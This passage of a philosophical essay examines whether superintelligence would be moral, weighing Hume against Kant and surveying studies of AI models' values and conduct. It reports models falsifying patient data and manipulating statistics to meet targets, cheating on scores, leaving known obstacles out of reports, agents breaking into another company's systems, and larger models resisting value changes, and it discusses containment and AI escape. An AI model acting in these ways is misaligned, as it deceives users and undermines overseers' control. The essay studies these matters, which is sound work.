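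Even if Southan and his co-authors are right, their argument doesn't help the Kantian much. A machine could drop a bad goal without making a mistake, but nothing would steer it towards a good one, and a machine with good goals could drop them just as freely. The Kantian needs what Southan and colleagues call ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Bostrom's argument doesn't show that machines will lack it. He describes what a machine would do if it judged every possible change by the goals it already had, and a Kantian denies that a fully rational machine would always judge this way.

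### Replacing the word "intelligence"

Bostrom kept the word "intelligence" and gave it a narrow meaning. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, thought it safer to use another word, because people associate intelligence with being careful and reliable and think intelligent people are less likely to be dishonest. The associations vary by culture. Chinese people, for example, tend to include modesty and perseverance. Muehlhauser and Helm suspect that people make these associations partly because they feel warmly about intelligence and so assume that other good qualities come with it.

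Experts can make the same mistake. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines might be more moral than we are, and mentioned that criminals tend to have lower IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that whatever explains this correlation in humans, such as how our minds or societies work, may not exist in a machine. More recently, Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, described an unspoken assumption that better-performing AI will also be safer and more moral.

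Muehlhauser and Helm write instead about *optimization power*, the ability to achieve one's goals in many different environments, and call a machine with a great deal of it a "machine superoptimizer". If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it will be very good at making them. Nothing in the definition suggests that the machine will be honest, decide that it has made enough paperclips, or listen to a moral argument, and it need not be conscious.

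Replacing "intelligence" with "optimization power" avoids the dispute between Hume and Kant. Premises 1 and 5 sound plausible partly because "intelligent" and "rational" have similar meanings in ordinary speech, and both are compliments. With the replacement, premise 5 becomes the claim that systems that are better at achieving their goals are also more rational in Kant's sense. That claim needs a separate argument, which Chalmers doesn't give. Muehlhauser and Helm don't have to reject premise 6, since a superoptimizer could be dangerous whether or not a fully rational being would be moral.

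### What the definition leaves open

A Kantian can reply that this proves very little about actual machines. A definition of optimization power that leaves out morality separates the two concepts, but they could still go together in practice. The definition of body weight doesn't mention heartbeats either, yet an elephant's heart beats far more slowly than a mouse's. Perhaps engineers can't build a machine that handles the whole world at least as well as people do without also giving it the ability to question its goals. Müller and Cannon suspect something similar about general intelligence.

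*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a similar complaint. According to this forum essay, Bostrom's arguments support the reasonable claim that machines aren't guaranteed to be moral, but people then infer a much stronger claim about what AI will probably be like, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI.

At the end of his paper, Bostrom says that a superintelligence that only wants to calculate the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. This may be true if engineers write the goal directly into the program, because pi is much easier to define than welfare. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't support this claim, because it is only about what is possible.

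*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* tries to close this gap. It argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely wide range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. This is more useful than a claim about logical possibility, but people may never build many of the kinds of machine they could build.

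Muehlhauser and Helm also have a specific design in mind. They explain in a footnote that they don't mean reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to obtain rewards, but future systems with a utility function. In standard decision theory, such a system chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(a)=\sum_w P(w\mid a)\,U(w),$$

where *P* contains what it believes about the results of its actions and *U* contains what it values. If someone reverses the sign of *U*, a machine that was preventing as much suffering as it could will start causing as much as it can, without changing a single belief. This is probably the clearest picture of the Humean view there is.

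*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that decision theory assumes this separation between knowledge and values. The objection is fair, because the formula shows how a machine of this design would work but doesn't show that every mind must have such a design, a claim Chalmers doubted in footnote 20. Still, anyone who claims that intelligence *always* brings good values has to explain why nobody could build a superintelligence this way.

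Some critics also think Bostrom underestimates how much would change if moral truths could motivate by themselves. The forum essay *The domain of orthogonality* argues that this would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. It would if very intelligent systems had to understand moral truths, because that understanding would give them some motive to be good. But Bostrom worries about machines that can plan without this understanding, and self-motivating moral truths wouldn't rule them out.

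### Knowing what is right without caring

In his 2024 article in *Analysis*, Dung grants that a superintelligence can understand morality as well as anyone. He is responding to people who think moral reasoning depends on the same abilities as other reasoning. They argue that a superintelligence that is better than humans at every other kind of thinking should be better at moral thinking too, and should see that a life spent making paperclips isn't worthwhile.

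Dung accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence might be the best in the world at working out what it ought to do, and might write excellent ethics papers. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to act on its answers. It also has no reason to change its goal to fit them, since doing so would usually result in fewer paperclips.

Dung's reply relies on Bostrom's argument about preserving goals, but it needs only the weaker claim that knowing what is moral wouldn't by itself give a machine a reason to change its goal. He doesn't have to show that changing it would be irrational. The timing problem therefore does little to weaken his reply, although it makes it less certain that the machine would keep its goal forever.

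An obvious objection is that people do change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung replies that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Dung also replies that the final goals of many AI systems may come from a process unrelated to their reasoning, even if ours don't.

The comparison with food and oxygen is not very convincing. A hunger striker still has the goal of eating, but she acts against it for something she considers more important. If moral concerns can override even our strongest drives, it is odd to say that those drives are our only final goals. The paperclip machine, unlike her, has no other goal that could override its first one. But that is how Dung describes the machine, and a Kantian may doubt that a superintelligence would be like this. His other answer, which depends on evidence from reinforcement learning,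 is better.

Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence might depend on each other. If so, engineers might not be able to remove the first ability from a highly intelligent system without damaging the second. Railton's claim is about what would happen by default, which matters more for safety than what is merely possible, and he doesn't say that every superintelligence must be moral.

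Dung gives Railton the same answer, that ability is different from motivation. This works if "responding" to someone's pain means noticing it and judging correctly that it is bad. If it also means being inclined to help, then Railton's suggestion is already about motivation, and Dung's distinction doesn't refute it. Whether Railton's suggestion is right would then depend on evidence about how such abilities develop.

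Dung denies the conclusion of Chalmers's weaker argument, that intelligence constrains final goals. Which premise he would reject depends on what "rational" means. If being rational only requires reasoning well about what is moral, he would reject premise 6, because a machine might reason perfectly and not care. If it also requires acting on that reasoning, he would reject premise 5, because intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine will do so.

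### The argument from moral internalism

The Kantian's best answer to Dung is that nobody can really judge that something is right and not care at all. Dung discusses a version of this argument from Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018). It rests on the same three claims as Häggström's later "Tall Order", but states the third more exactly as moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If there are objective moral truths, as moral realists believe, and a superintelligence would know them, it seems to follow that it would necessarily be motivated to act morally.

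Dung shows that both realism and internalism have respectable support. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. The split was 41% for internalism and 45% for externalism, the view that a person can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without feeling any motive to do it.

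The argument works only if both views are true. The survey figures Dung gives don't show how many specialists hold both, but they put the share between about 7% and 41%. If the two opinions were independent, it would be about 27%. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

Many internalists also accept only a conditional version of their view, on which a moral judgement motivates people if they are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, start from the observation that we doubt people's sincerity if they say that eating meat is wrong but show no reluctance to eat it. A machine may not be psychologically normal, so the version that requires normality gives little reason to expect moral judgements to motivate it. The version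 that requires practical rationality is closer to Kant's view, but it applies to a superintelligence only if the superintelligence would be practically rational, and showing that is again the problem with premise 5.

A motive can also be too weak to make a difference. Someone may know that she should give up her seat on a train and feel slightly motivated to do so, but stay seated. So the argument would have to show that the superintelligence's moral motive was strong enough to outweigh its other goals.

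Dung sets these problems aside and grants the strong version of internalism, but still rejects the conclusion. He says internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, not a prediction about what happens to people after they make one. He considers amoralists, who understand morality very well in theory and may even teach it, but aren't moved by it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists don't usually deny that such people exist, but say that when amoralists call something wrong, they don't really mean it, or perhaps lack the concept. On one account, amoralists use "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong.

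The same applies to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism would mean that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, but wouldn't prevent the deaths.

Suppose we count a promise as sincere only if the speaker intends to keep it. This doesn't make it safer to lend money to a con man, because the lender still has to find out whether his promise is sincere. Similarly, in Häggström's argument, a strict definition of moral judgement makes internalism true, but it also makes it much more doubtful that a superintelligence would make such judgements at all. A superintelligence could easily know what people call wrong, and predict what a good person would do, without making a moral judgement in the strict sense.

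A Kantian can answer that the machine would then lack some understanding. Some philosophers, such as John McDowell, have argued that a virtuous person sees a situation differently from someone who isn't moved by it. If a person who isn't moved by a stranger's suffering doesn't fully understand it, and a superintelligence understands everything better than we do, then a superintelligence can't be an amoralist. This argument is better than the one Dung considers, because it explains why intelligence would bring moral concern. But a torturer may understand his victim's pain well enough to make it worse. The argument works only if there is some part of suffering that nobody can understand without caring, and if a machine must understand that part to plan well.

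### What a Kantian would still have to show

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Dung yet. *Against Coercion* defends a conclusion he rejects, but only if moral realism is true and the AI is "a genuine moral agent". It adds that such an AI would have a duty to disobey its designers if their values conflicted with the objectively correct ones. Dung's point about sincerity applies to the word "genuine". If an agent must care about morality to count as genuine, then genuine moral agents care about it by definition, but nobody has shown that a superintelligence would be one.

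Other recent work suggests that a superintelligence could be safe without being moral. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin grants that machines can have any goals but disputes Bostrom's claim that almost any goal would give them a reason to acquire enormous resources. He notes that Bostrom, who finds reasons to seize power, argues in a similar way to Kant and Korsgaard, who hoped to find reasons to help others and respect humanity. All three look for reasons that agents have almost regardless of what they want. Sharadin argues that Bostrom's conclusion needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and that the main philosophical accounts don't support it. If he is right, people have less to fear from an amoral machine, but his argument gives no reason to expect a moral one and so doesn't support premise 6.

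Bostrom, like Muehlhauser and Helm, shows that people can describe a very capable and dangerous machine without deciding whether Kant was right about reason, but this doesn't refute the Kantian view. It does mean that no one can rely on the scenario as a guarantee, because a machine might be intelligent only in the sense these writers use. Whether the machines people actually build will be like that remains unproven. Dung comes closer to attacking the scenario by arguing that even perfect moral reasoning might not change a machine's goals. But in a summary for a philosophy blog, he calls most of his argument negative, meaning that it answers objections to the orthogonality thesis and does little to prove it.

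Dung says that to undermine the thesis, its opponents must show that a system needs certain final goals to have, or learn, certain problem-solving abilities. A Kantian who wanted to rescue Chalmers's scenario would also have to show that those final goals are moral.

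## Evidence on whether intelligence and morality go together

Even if intelligence is possible without morality, the two might usually go together, and whether they do is partly an empirical question. Evidence of moral knowledge, which is judging correctly what is right, differs from evidence of moral conduct, which is doing it. Only moral conduct would make a superintelligence safe, but moral knowledge is much easier to test.

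### Clever people and psychopaths

Muehlhauser and Helm quote J. Storrs Hall's 2007 claim about conduct, that criminality is "strongly and negatively correlated with IQ".

Some of the correlation between low IQ and crime could arise because less intelligent criminals are caught more often. Suppose 100 people with high IQs and 100 people with low IQs commit the same crime, and the police catch 20 of the first group and 40 of the second. The records will contain twice as many criminals with low IQs, although both groups behaved equally badly. Intelligent people may also have better jobs to lose, and more ways to harm others without breaking the law.

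Muehlhauser and Helm object that the causes of the correlation may be missing in machines. This objection holds even if intelligent people do behave better. For example, if clever people avoid crime because prison would ruin their careers, the correlation is no evidence of how a machine that nobody can punish would behave.

Dung also cites an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and most of the outstanding ones soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. Their intelligence seems to have helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. But many of them were Jewish, and a 1933 law removed Jews from university posts, so their leaving is weak evidence of unusual moral insight. Two winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were also enthusiastic Nazis.

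Peter Railton's argument from psychopathy is more promising because it suggests why intelligence and morality might be connected. He hypothesizes that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence depend on each other. According to Dung, Railton supports this partly by citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If psychopaths lacked only concern for others, they should learn everything else as well as other people do.

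Psychologists have found that intelligence and morality don't always go together. In a 1987 experiment by Joseph Newman and colleagues, prisoners played a card game for money in which the chance of losing rose steadily. The psychopathic prisoners played longer than the others and lost more. But the difference disappeared when everyone had to wait five seconds after each card.

Results like this show that a lack of moral concern and a problem with learning can occur in the same people, but not that either causes the other. Both might come from a difficulty in attending to anything except the reward at hand, and the effect of the pause suggests something like this. A machine without that difficulty could learn well from its losses and still care about nobody. And if psychopaths can understand morality without being moved by it, as Dung suggests, then even if Railton is right about learning,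 a superintelligence might be sure to acquire moral knowledge but not moral concern.

### Systems trained for a reward

Dung also draws some evidence for the orthogonality thesis from reinforcement learning. He says that engineers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function (the rule that scores its actions), provided that rewards aren't too rare to learn from. Even large models capable of sophisticated processing can learn to maximise something as simple as a video game score. If we count what such a system is trained to maximise as its final goal, its goal is independent of its skill.

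His example is game-playing systems that collect rewards by moving in circles indefinitely. In the best-known case, which OpenAI described in 2016, a system was supposed to win a boat race but got points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

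This is good evidence about narrow skills. But the boat-racing system had no information about people, so its behavior doesn't show whether a system with moral knowledge would act on it. Dung says it is an open question whether designers could train a system to solve many complex real-world problems using a wide variety of rewards. If only some rewards would work, broad ability would constrain a system's goals, as Chalmers's weaker argument concludes. Dung also doubts how far the evidence applies to systems trained in other ways, since their final goals are harder to identify.

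Today's language models get much of their broad ability from learning to predict enormous amounts of human writing, before developers train them further with reinforcement learning. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models, because in learning to imitate human arguments they also learn the values implicit in them. On this view, their answers typically have to be both factually correct and morally good. If this is right, ability and decent values do go together in language models, but for a reason that has little to do with Kant, since the models would get their values from people, much as a child might, and not from reason. The argument is also about models' answers, which are better evidence of what models know than of what they will do.

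### What larger models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences at all. They gave 23 models choices between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Because the answers varied, they repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

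$$\Phi(d/s),\qquad d=\mu_x-\mu_y,\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2.$$

Here *d* is the difference between the two average utilities, *s* measures how much the answers vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x*'s average utility is 1 higher than *y*'s, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If no set of numbers fits the answers well, the model has no consistent ranking.

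The numbers fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest, the chance that three preferences would form a cycle, like the one with tea, coffee and water, fell below 1%. More capable models, as measured by a broad multiple-choice exam, also had preferences more similar to one another's.

A Humean can easily accept the first result, because consistency doesn't determine what a system wants. The growing similarity between the models looks more like what a Kantian who expects convergence would predict, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that it comes from overlap in their training data.

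The preferences are mixed. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how much GPT-4o valued different numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it might deny preferring one country's people to another's. These values are hard to reconcile with Kant's claim that people have a dignity and not a price, or with a theory that allows trade-offs but counts everyone equally.

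Larger models were also more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, with some exceptions. This is probably the study's most encouraging result for Chalmers's scenario. But larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. Chalmers thought better values and less human control might occur together, and Bostrom would expect a capable system to protect its values whether they were good or bad.

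Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option they valued most in over 60% of cases, but the choices were hypothetical.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found even more agreement. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had ten models, five American and five Chinese, choose between actions that expressed values such as benevolence, security and achievement. The correlation between how often two models favoured each value was at least 0.99 for every pair, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

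The models' average priorities also matched the human average, with a correlation of 0.99. A system much more moral than people should disagree with the average person on some questions, as the early opponents of slavery did. These models seem to have learned what people generally value without going beyond it, although models and people with similar overall priorities could still disagree about particular cases. Huang and colleagues attribute the agreement to developers' training of the models to align with human values. This differs from Mazeika and colleagues' explanation, but neither explanation involves the models reaching agreement by reasoning about ethics.

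### Knowing what is wrong and doing it

A model's account of its own values poorly predicts its choices. Huang and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire about values, and their answers correlated at only 0.32 with their choices in the Reddit scenarios. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41.

Some evidence suggests that the gap between models' moral reasoning and their actions shrinks as models improve. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares the stage of moral development that a model's explanations seem to reflect with the actions it chooses. The two were fairly closely associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some mid-sized models gave high-minded explanations but chose actions that fitted less developed reasoning. The largest models trained for reasoning did this least. One would expect this if better reasoning helped models act on their principles,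 but choosing an action in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, came closer to testing conduct. They tested 12 models on simulated computer systems in 40 scenarios where breaking a rule would help the models reach a target. In one scenario, a model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database were eligible. The other 25 had test results just above the limit. One model treated these 25 results as probable data entry errors, without any evidence, and replaced them with lower ones.

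Li and colleagues ran each scenario twice, once telling the model to reach the target and once describing the target only as desirable. A panel of AI judges then rated the severity of any misconduct. Li and colleagues also showed each model its own actions and asked it to judge them. The two sets of judgments measure conduct and knowledge separately, and are shown here for seven of the models.

| Model | Runs with misconduct | Share of that misconduct the model later judged unethical |
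| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 82.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 28.8% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 93.9% |

The models judged 247 of their 298 cases of misconduct (83%) to be unethical, so ignorance doesn't explain most of it. Across the 11 models that misbehaved, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.3: models that were better at recognising their own misconduct tended to behave slightly worse. Eleven models are too few to make much of this, and the comparison leaves out Claude Opus 4.7, which had no misconduct to judge. But the figures provide no evidence that moral knowledge led to good conduct.

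Newer models didn't reliably behave better either. When Li and colleagues compared nine of the models with their predecessors, the rate of misconduct had fallen for five and risen for four. Only two of the changes were too large to attribute to chance, and both were increases. The rate rose from 6.3% of runs for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Three other families, however, committed clearly less serious misconduct than before.

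Changing the setting could affect behavior more than changing the model. In two of the scenarios, the models had to check whether experimental results met a statistical threshold and then write a report. The same models, with the same intelligence, manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a scientific journal, but in 4.5% when it was for a grant application to the US National Science Foundation.

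Li and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates of misconduct in real use, because the scenarios are artificial and no human checked the AI judges' scores. Models misbehaved less in other tests. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) reports that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) rarely broke rules to complete a task. They did so more often when a shortcut was more useful, but raising the stakes had less effect. There was no direct evidence that they were planning strategically against users. Even rare misconduct of this kind, though, is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing the rules is enough to make a model follow them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models that score well on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively as agents when their goals conflict or they come under social pressure.

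### The newest models

OpenAI recently developed a model that was more capable but less trustworthy than the one before it. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI scrapped the release because the model was worse than the previous one at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done, and at staying within the limits of what they had authorised.

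OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within those limits and avoiding "laziness" when it runs into difficulties. If she is right, some of the persistence that makes a model capable also makes it more likely to overstep. That would be a reason to expect conduct to get worse as capability increases, unless developers train for both.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that the new model did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. He thinks similar scores mean developers are falling behind on safety, because more capable models are harder to keep safe.

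Other results for GPT-6.2 Astra are much better. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a comparison by the security company Gray Swan of how often models find a way to score well without doing the task they were given. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate reported, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such large gaps are hard to explain by intelligence alone, since these are all recent models from leading developers. The low rates show that a very capable model needn't cheat, but a model that avoids this kind of cheating can still give an incomplete report of its work, as GPT-6.2 Astra apparently did.

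A real incident shows the same unevenness. Last summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test. *Trilemma* (2026) points out that agents in this incident still refused to email a real person. One explained, "It's likely unwanted contact or social engineering, so I should veto". They seem to have had much stricter standards for dealing with people than with computers. In *Trilemma*'s own experiments, where agents handled ordinary office tasks with colleagues, their unauthorised behaviour was mostly mild. The paper attributes some of the worse behaviour in other reports to reinforcement learning on coding and cybersecurity tasks.

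We can't use incidents to estimate how often models misbehave, because people hear mostly about the cases that went wrong. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for disclosing such behaviour, together with six reports covering the previous six months. The reports show that a highly capable model can behave badly, but to learn whether models are getting better or worse, we would also need to know how much work they did in that time.

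### Training or reasoning

Another weakness of comparing different companies' models is that the models differ in both intelligence and training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, separated the two better than most. He wrote 248 scenarios with the help of AI models. For each scenario, he asked every tested model what another person should do and, separately, what it would do itself.

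In one scenario, a hospital employee has to report the average waiting time in the emergency room. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would bring in a bonus that funds her job. OLMo-3, a small model, judged that she should report the true figure. When put in her place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that passed the study's checks, OLMo-3 acted against its own judgement in about one in five, and did so less often without the pressure.

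Reblitz-Richardson then compared two models that different developers had made from the same version of Llama 3.1, and which differed only in their later training. Meta's version acted against its own moral judgement, whereas the version from the research institute Ai2 showed no detectable gap between judgement and action. So later training can change whether a model acts on its moral judgement. Li and colleagues similarly suspect that a model's ability to recognise its own misconduct depends more on training than on capability.

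OLMo-3 and Meta's model also did what they had judged right more often when they thought about the stakes before acting. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to supporting the Kantian view, because more reasoning made the same model behave better by its own standards. But part of the original gap between judgment and action may have come from the design of the test, which let the models reason before judging but asked them to act immediately.

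Reblitz-Richardson also tested where the models' reasoning led, using scenarios in which following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Thinking about the stakes still made OLMo-3 more likely to follow the rule. A Kantian would hope for reflection to lead an agent to ask whether the rule was right, but here it seems mainly to have made the model more obedient. All of these models are small, and larger ones might behave differently.

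No model in these tests is fully rational in Kant's sense, so their misconduct doesn't refute his claim that a fully rational being would be fully moral. A Kantian can say that if a model falsifies data and then condemns doing so, its reason doesn't yet govern its actions. Good conduct wouldn't confirm Kant's claim either, because developers train models to behave well. The evidence does count against a further assumption Chalmers's scenario needs, that machines will become steadily more moral as they become more rational. But morality could still loosely track intelligence if rationality guaranteed morality only at a level far above today's models, and no test of today's models could rule that out.

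A fairer test would be to train increasingly capable systems without any moral instruction and see whether they came to treat people better. Developers could leave out the later training that rewards good behaviour. Removing moral judgements from the text a model first learns from would be much harder, because people express them in novels, news reports, history books and ordinary conversation. A system that had read none of this would know very little about people and might harm them out of ignorance.

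## Chalmers's advice to build in good values, and an objection to it

People who design AI systems can't wait for philosophers to settle whether Hume or Kant was right, and no test of today's models will settle it. Chalmers advises them to give machines good values from the start. He sets out most of this advice before he mentions Hume or Kant, while still assuming that intelligence and values are independent.

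Chalmers isn't confident that anyone will follow his advice. Several of his recommendations would slow AI down or limit what it can do, and companies, researchers and armies competing to build it would have a reason to ignore them. He mostly leaves this problem aside and asks what it would be good to do in principle.

### Which machines, and which values

Designers could try to avoid the issue of values by building AI that answers questions or carries out tasks but has no goals of its own. Chalmers thinks such a system might be less dangerous than an autonomous one, at least in responsible hands, and that there is perhaps a case for building it first. But he doesn't expect this to work for long, because somebody will eventually build AI with abilities like ours, if only by emulating a brain, and then enhance it.

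Chalmers's first choice is to make AI out of people, by enhancing human brains or emulating them on computers. These systems would start with human values. Some of these values would drift, since emulations that wanted to survive might come to care more about emulations than other people do. Human values also have faults, because people desire things that on reflection they would rather not desire, but at least we understand these faults well. But Chalmers admits that researchers may reach AI+ by some other method first, and he thinks trying to stop them is probably unrealistic.

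For machines that don't come from people, Chalmers recommends two basic values: human survival and well-being, and obedience to human commands. He calls these "Asimovian", after the novelist Isaac Asimov, whose robots must not harm people and must obey them unless obeying would hurt someone. Chalmers doesn't rank his two values, although they would conflict whenever one person told a machine to hurt another. He also wants machines to value much of what people value, such as scientific progress, peace and justice.

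A machine could value these things in two ways, and Chalmers sees a danger in each. It could want people's values to be fulfilled, whatever they are, but then it might change those values to make them easier to fulfil. For example, it might make a woman who longs to be a concert pianist content with humming. Or it could value the same things directly, in which case a machine that valued doing science might want telescopes for itself.

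Designers also have to get the values into the machine. If they program it to follow decision theory, they can control its values by writing its utility function. Muehlhauser and Helm discuss much the same proposal, that programmers should make an AI want what we want before it improves itself beyond our control. They object that human values are complex and hard to specify. They think the most promising approach starts from ideal preferences, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

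Training gives designers less control. Chalmers points out that they can choose only the starting state, the learning algorithm and what happens during learning. Artificial evolution worries him more, because a system that evolved by out-reproducing its rivals is not especially likely to defer to another species. Designers can still reward the actions they like, but he claims only that this produces a system disposed to act in those ways. An assistant rewarded for admitting mistakes might come to value honesty or just looking honest, and it would behave the same way in either case until it had a chance to hide a mistake.

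Developers train today's leading systems instead of writing down their goals, so this less reassuring part of the advice applies to them. Training can affect whether a small model acts on its moral judgement, but nobody knows whether values instilled through training would last through many generations of self-improvement.

### A cautious intelligence explosion

Ideally, designers could prove that a machine and all its successors will always keep certain benign values. Yudkowsky has advocated "provably friendly" AI of this kind. Chalmers regards it as an ideal to aim for, but thinks it would be optimistic to expect the first AI to come about this way. He suggests making as sure as possible that the first generation of AI+ shares our values, and then leaving it to work out how to preserve them. This is sensible if Hume was right, because an AI+ would be better at design than we are, and if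 it shared our values it would want its successors to share them too.

He also proposes a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which designers give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems. People could then study each generation and decide whether to go on to the next, which might begin with the same aversion. With the 49 generations in the earlier example, a hundredfold rise in intelligence would take about half a century if people studied each generation for a year, or about four years if they studied each for a month. Chalmers says the method is far from foolproof but might improve the chances of a good outcome.

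While early systems live in simulated worlds, Chalmers advises people not to communicate with them or let them learn much about humans, since even human texts could help an AI++ escape. If people don't like what they see, they can leave a system isolated and slow its clock. But switching it off may be unacceptable, since he thinks this would be a form of genocide if the system were conscious.

He sums up his advice in footnote 25 as seven maxims, which in slightly different words are:

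1. Start with AI based on humans, if possible.
2. Otherwise, give AI values that are friendly to humans.
3. Make the first AIs averse to creating successors.
4. Don't hurry.
5. Build AI inside virtual worlds.
6. Leave no "red pills", meaning ways out of the virtual world, like the pill in the film *The Matrix*.
7. Let in as little information as possible.

Developers of language models do the opposite of the seventh maxim, since they begin by training a model on enormous amounts of human writing. If Chalmers is right about what an AI++ could learn from human texts, the successors to today's models will already have the material to learn it.

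### Whether the advice depends on Hume

The first four maxims summarise advice that Chalmers gives before the Kantian passage, and the other three come from the section that follows it. After saying that a machine might reject its predecessors' values as irrational, he doesn't revise the maxims or explain why they don't need revising. The next section discusses how people should check systems that they have designed to be benign. He never argues explicitly in the article that designers should follow the same advice if Kant is right.

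Chalmers's 2012 reply to his critics doesn't fill the gap, since it mentions neither Hume nor Kant. In response to Hanson's proposal to rely on laws and contracts, he says that people may not have enough to offer a much more powerful AI+ in return for its loyalty, and he points to what has happened when one human society has invaded another's land. He concludes that the values of AI systems must still fall "within an appropriate range". This is a weaker requirement than the article's. Machines that valued keeping agreements and living in a stable society could meet it without valuing all the particular things that people value.

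In the same reply, Chalmers says he isn't sure he agrees with Roman Yampolskiy that people should never release an AI from confinement, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. He thinks somebody will probably build an unconfined AI+ eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI nanny", an AI+ that would stop anyone from building more AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers objects that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. He expects that by the time people had built a nanny at one level, there would be an ordinary AI at the next level, and the nanny would be obsolete. This is a good objection, but it also applies to Chalmers's own cautious intelligence explosion. A system that shares human values and is averse to creating successors is presumably harder to build than one that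 isn't, so less careful developers might get ahead.

### The case for instilling values anyway

Chalmers could have defended his advice by comparing what happens if designers follow it with what happens if they don't:

| | Designers instil good values | Designers don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hume is right** | AI++ is benign, if the values survive | AI++ wants whatever it happens to want, which is probably a disaster for humans |
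| **Kant is right** | AI++ is moral, and AI+ is probably safe along the way | AI++ is moral, but AI+ may be dangerous along the way |

Instilling values helps greatly if Hume is right. If Kant is right, it makes little difference to AI++, whose own reasoning would lead it to morality. But it could still help with AI+, which might be powerful enough to cause a disaster before it was rational enough to be moral. So instilling good values seems better in either case.

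If this is correct, designers don't need to know how likely each view is, and Chalmers's uncertainty about Hume and Kant doesn't matter for his advice. In practice, instilling values takes time and money and may let a competitor get ahead, but the conclusion still holds if these drawbacks are small. Suppose instilling values gains 55 points if Hume is right and nothing if Kant is right, and the drawbacks lose 1 point either way. Designers should then instill them if the chance that Hume is right is above about 2%.

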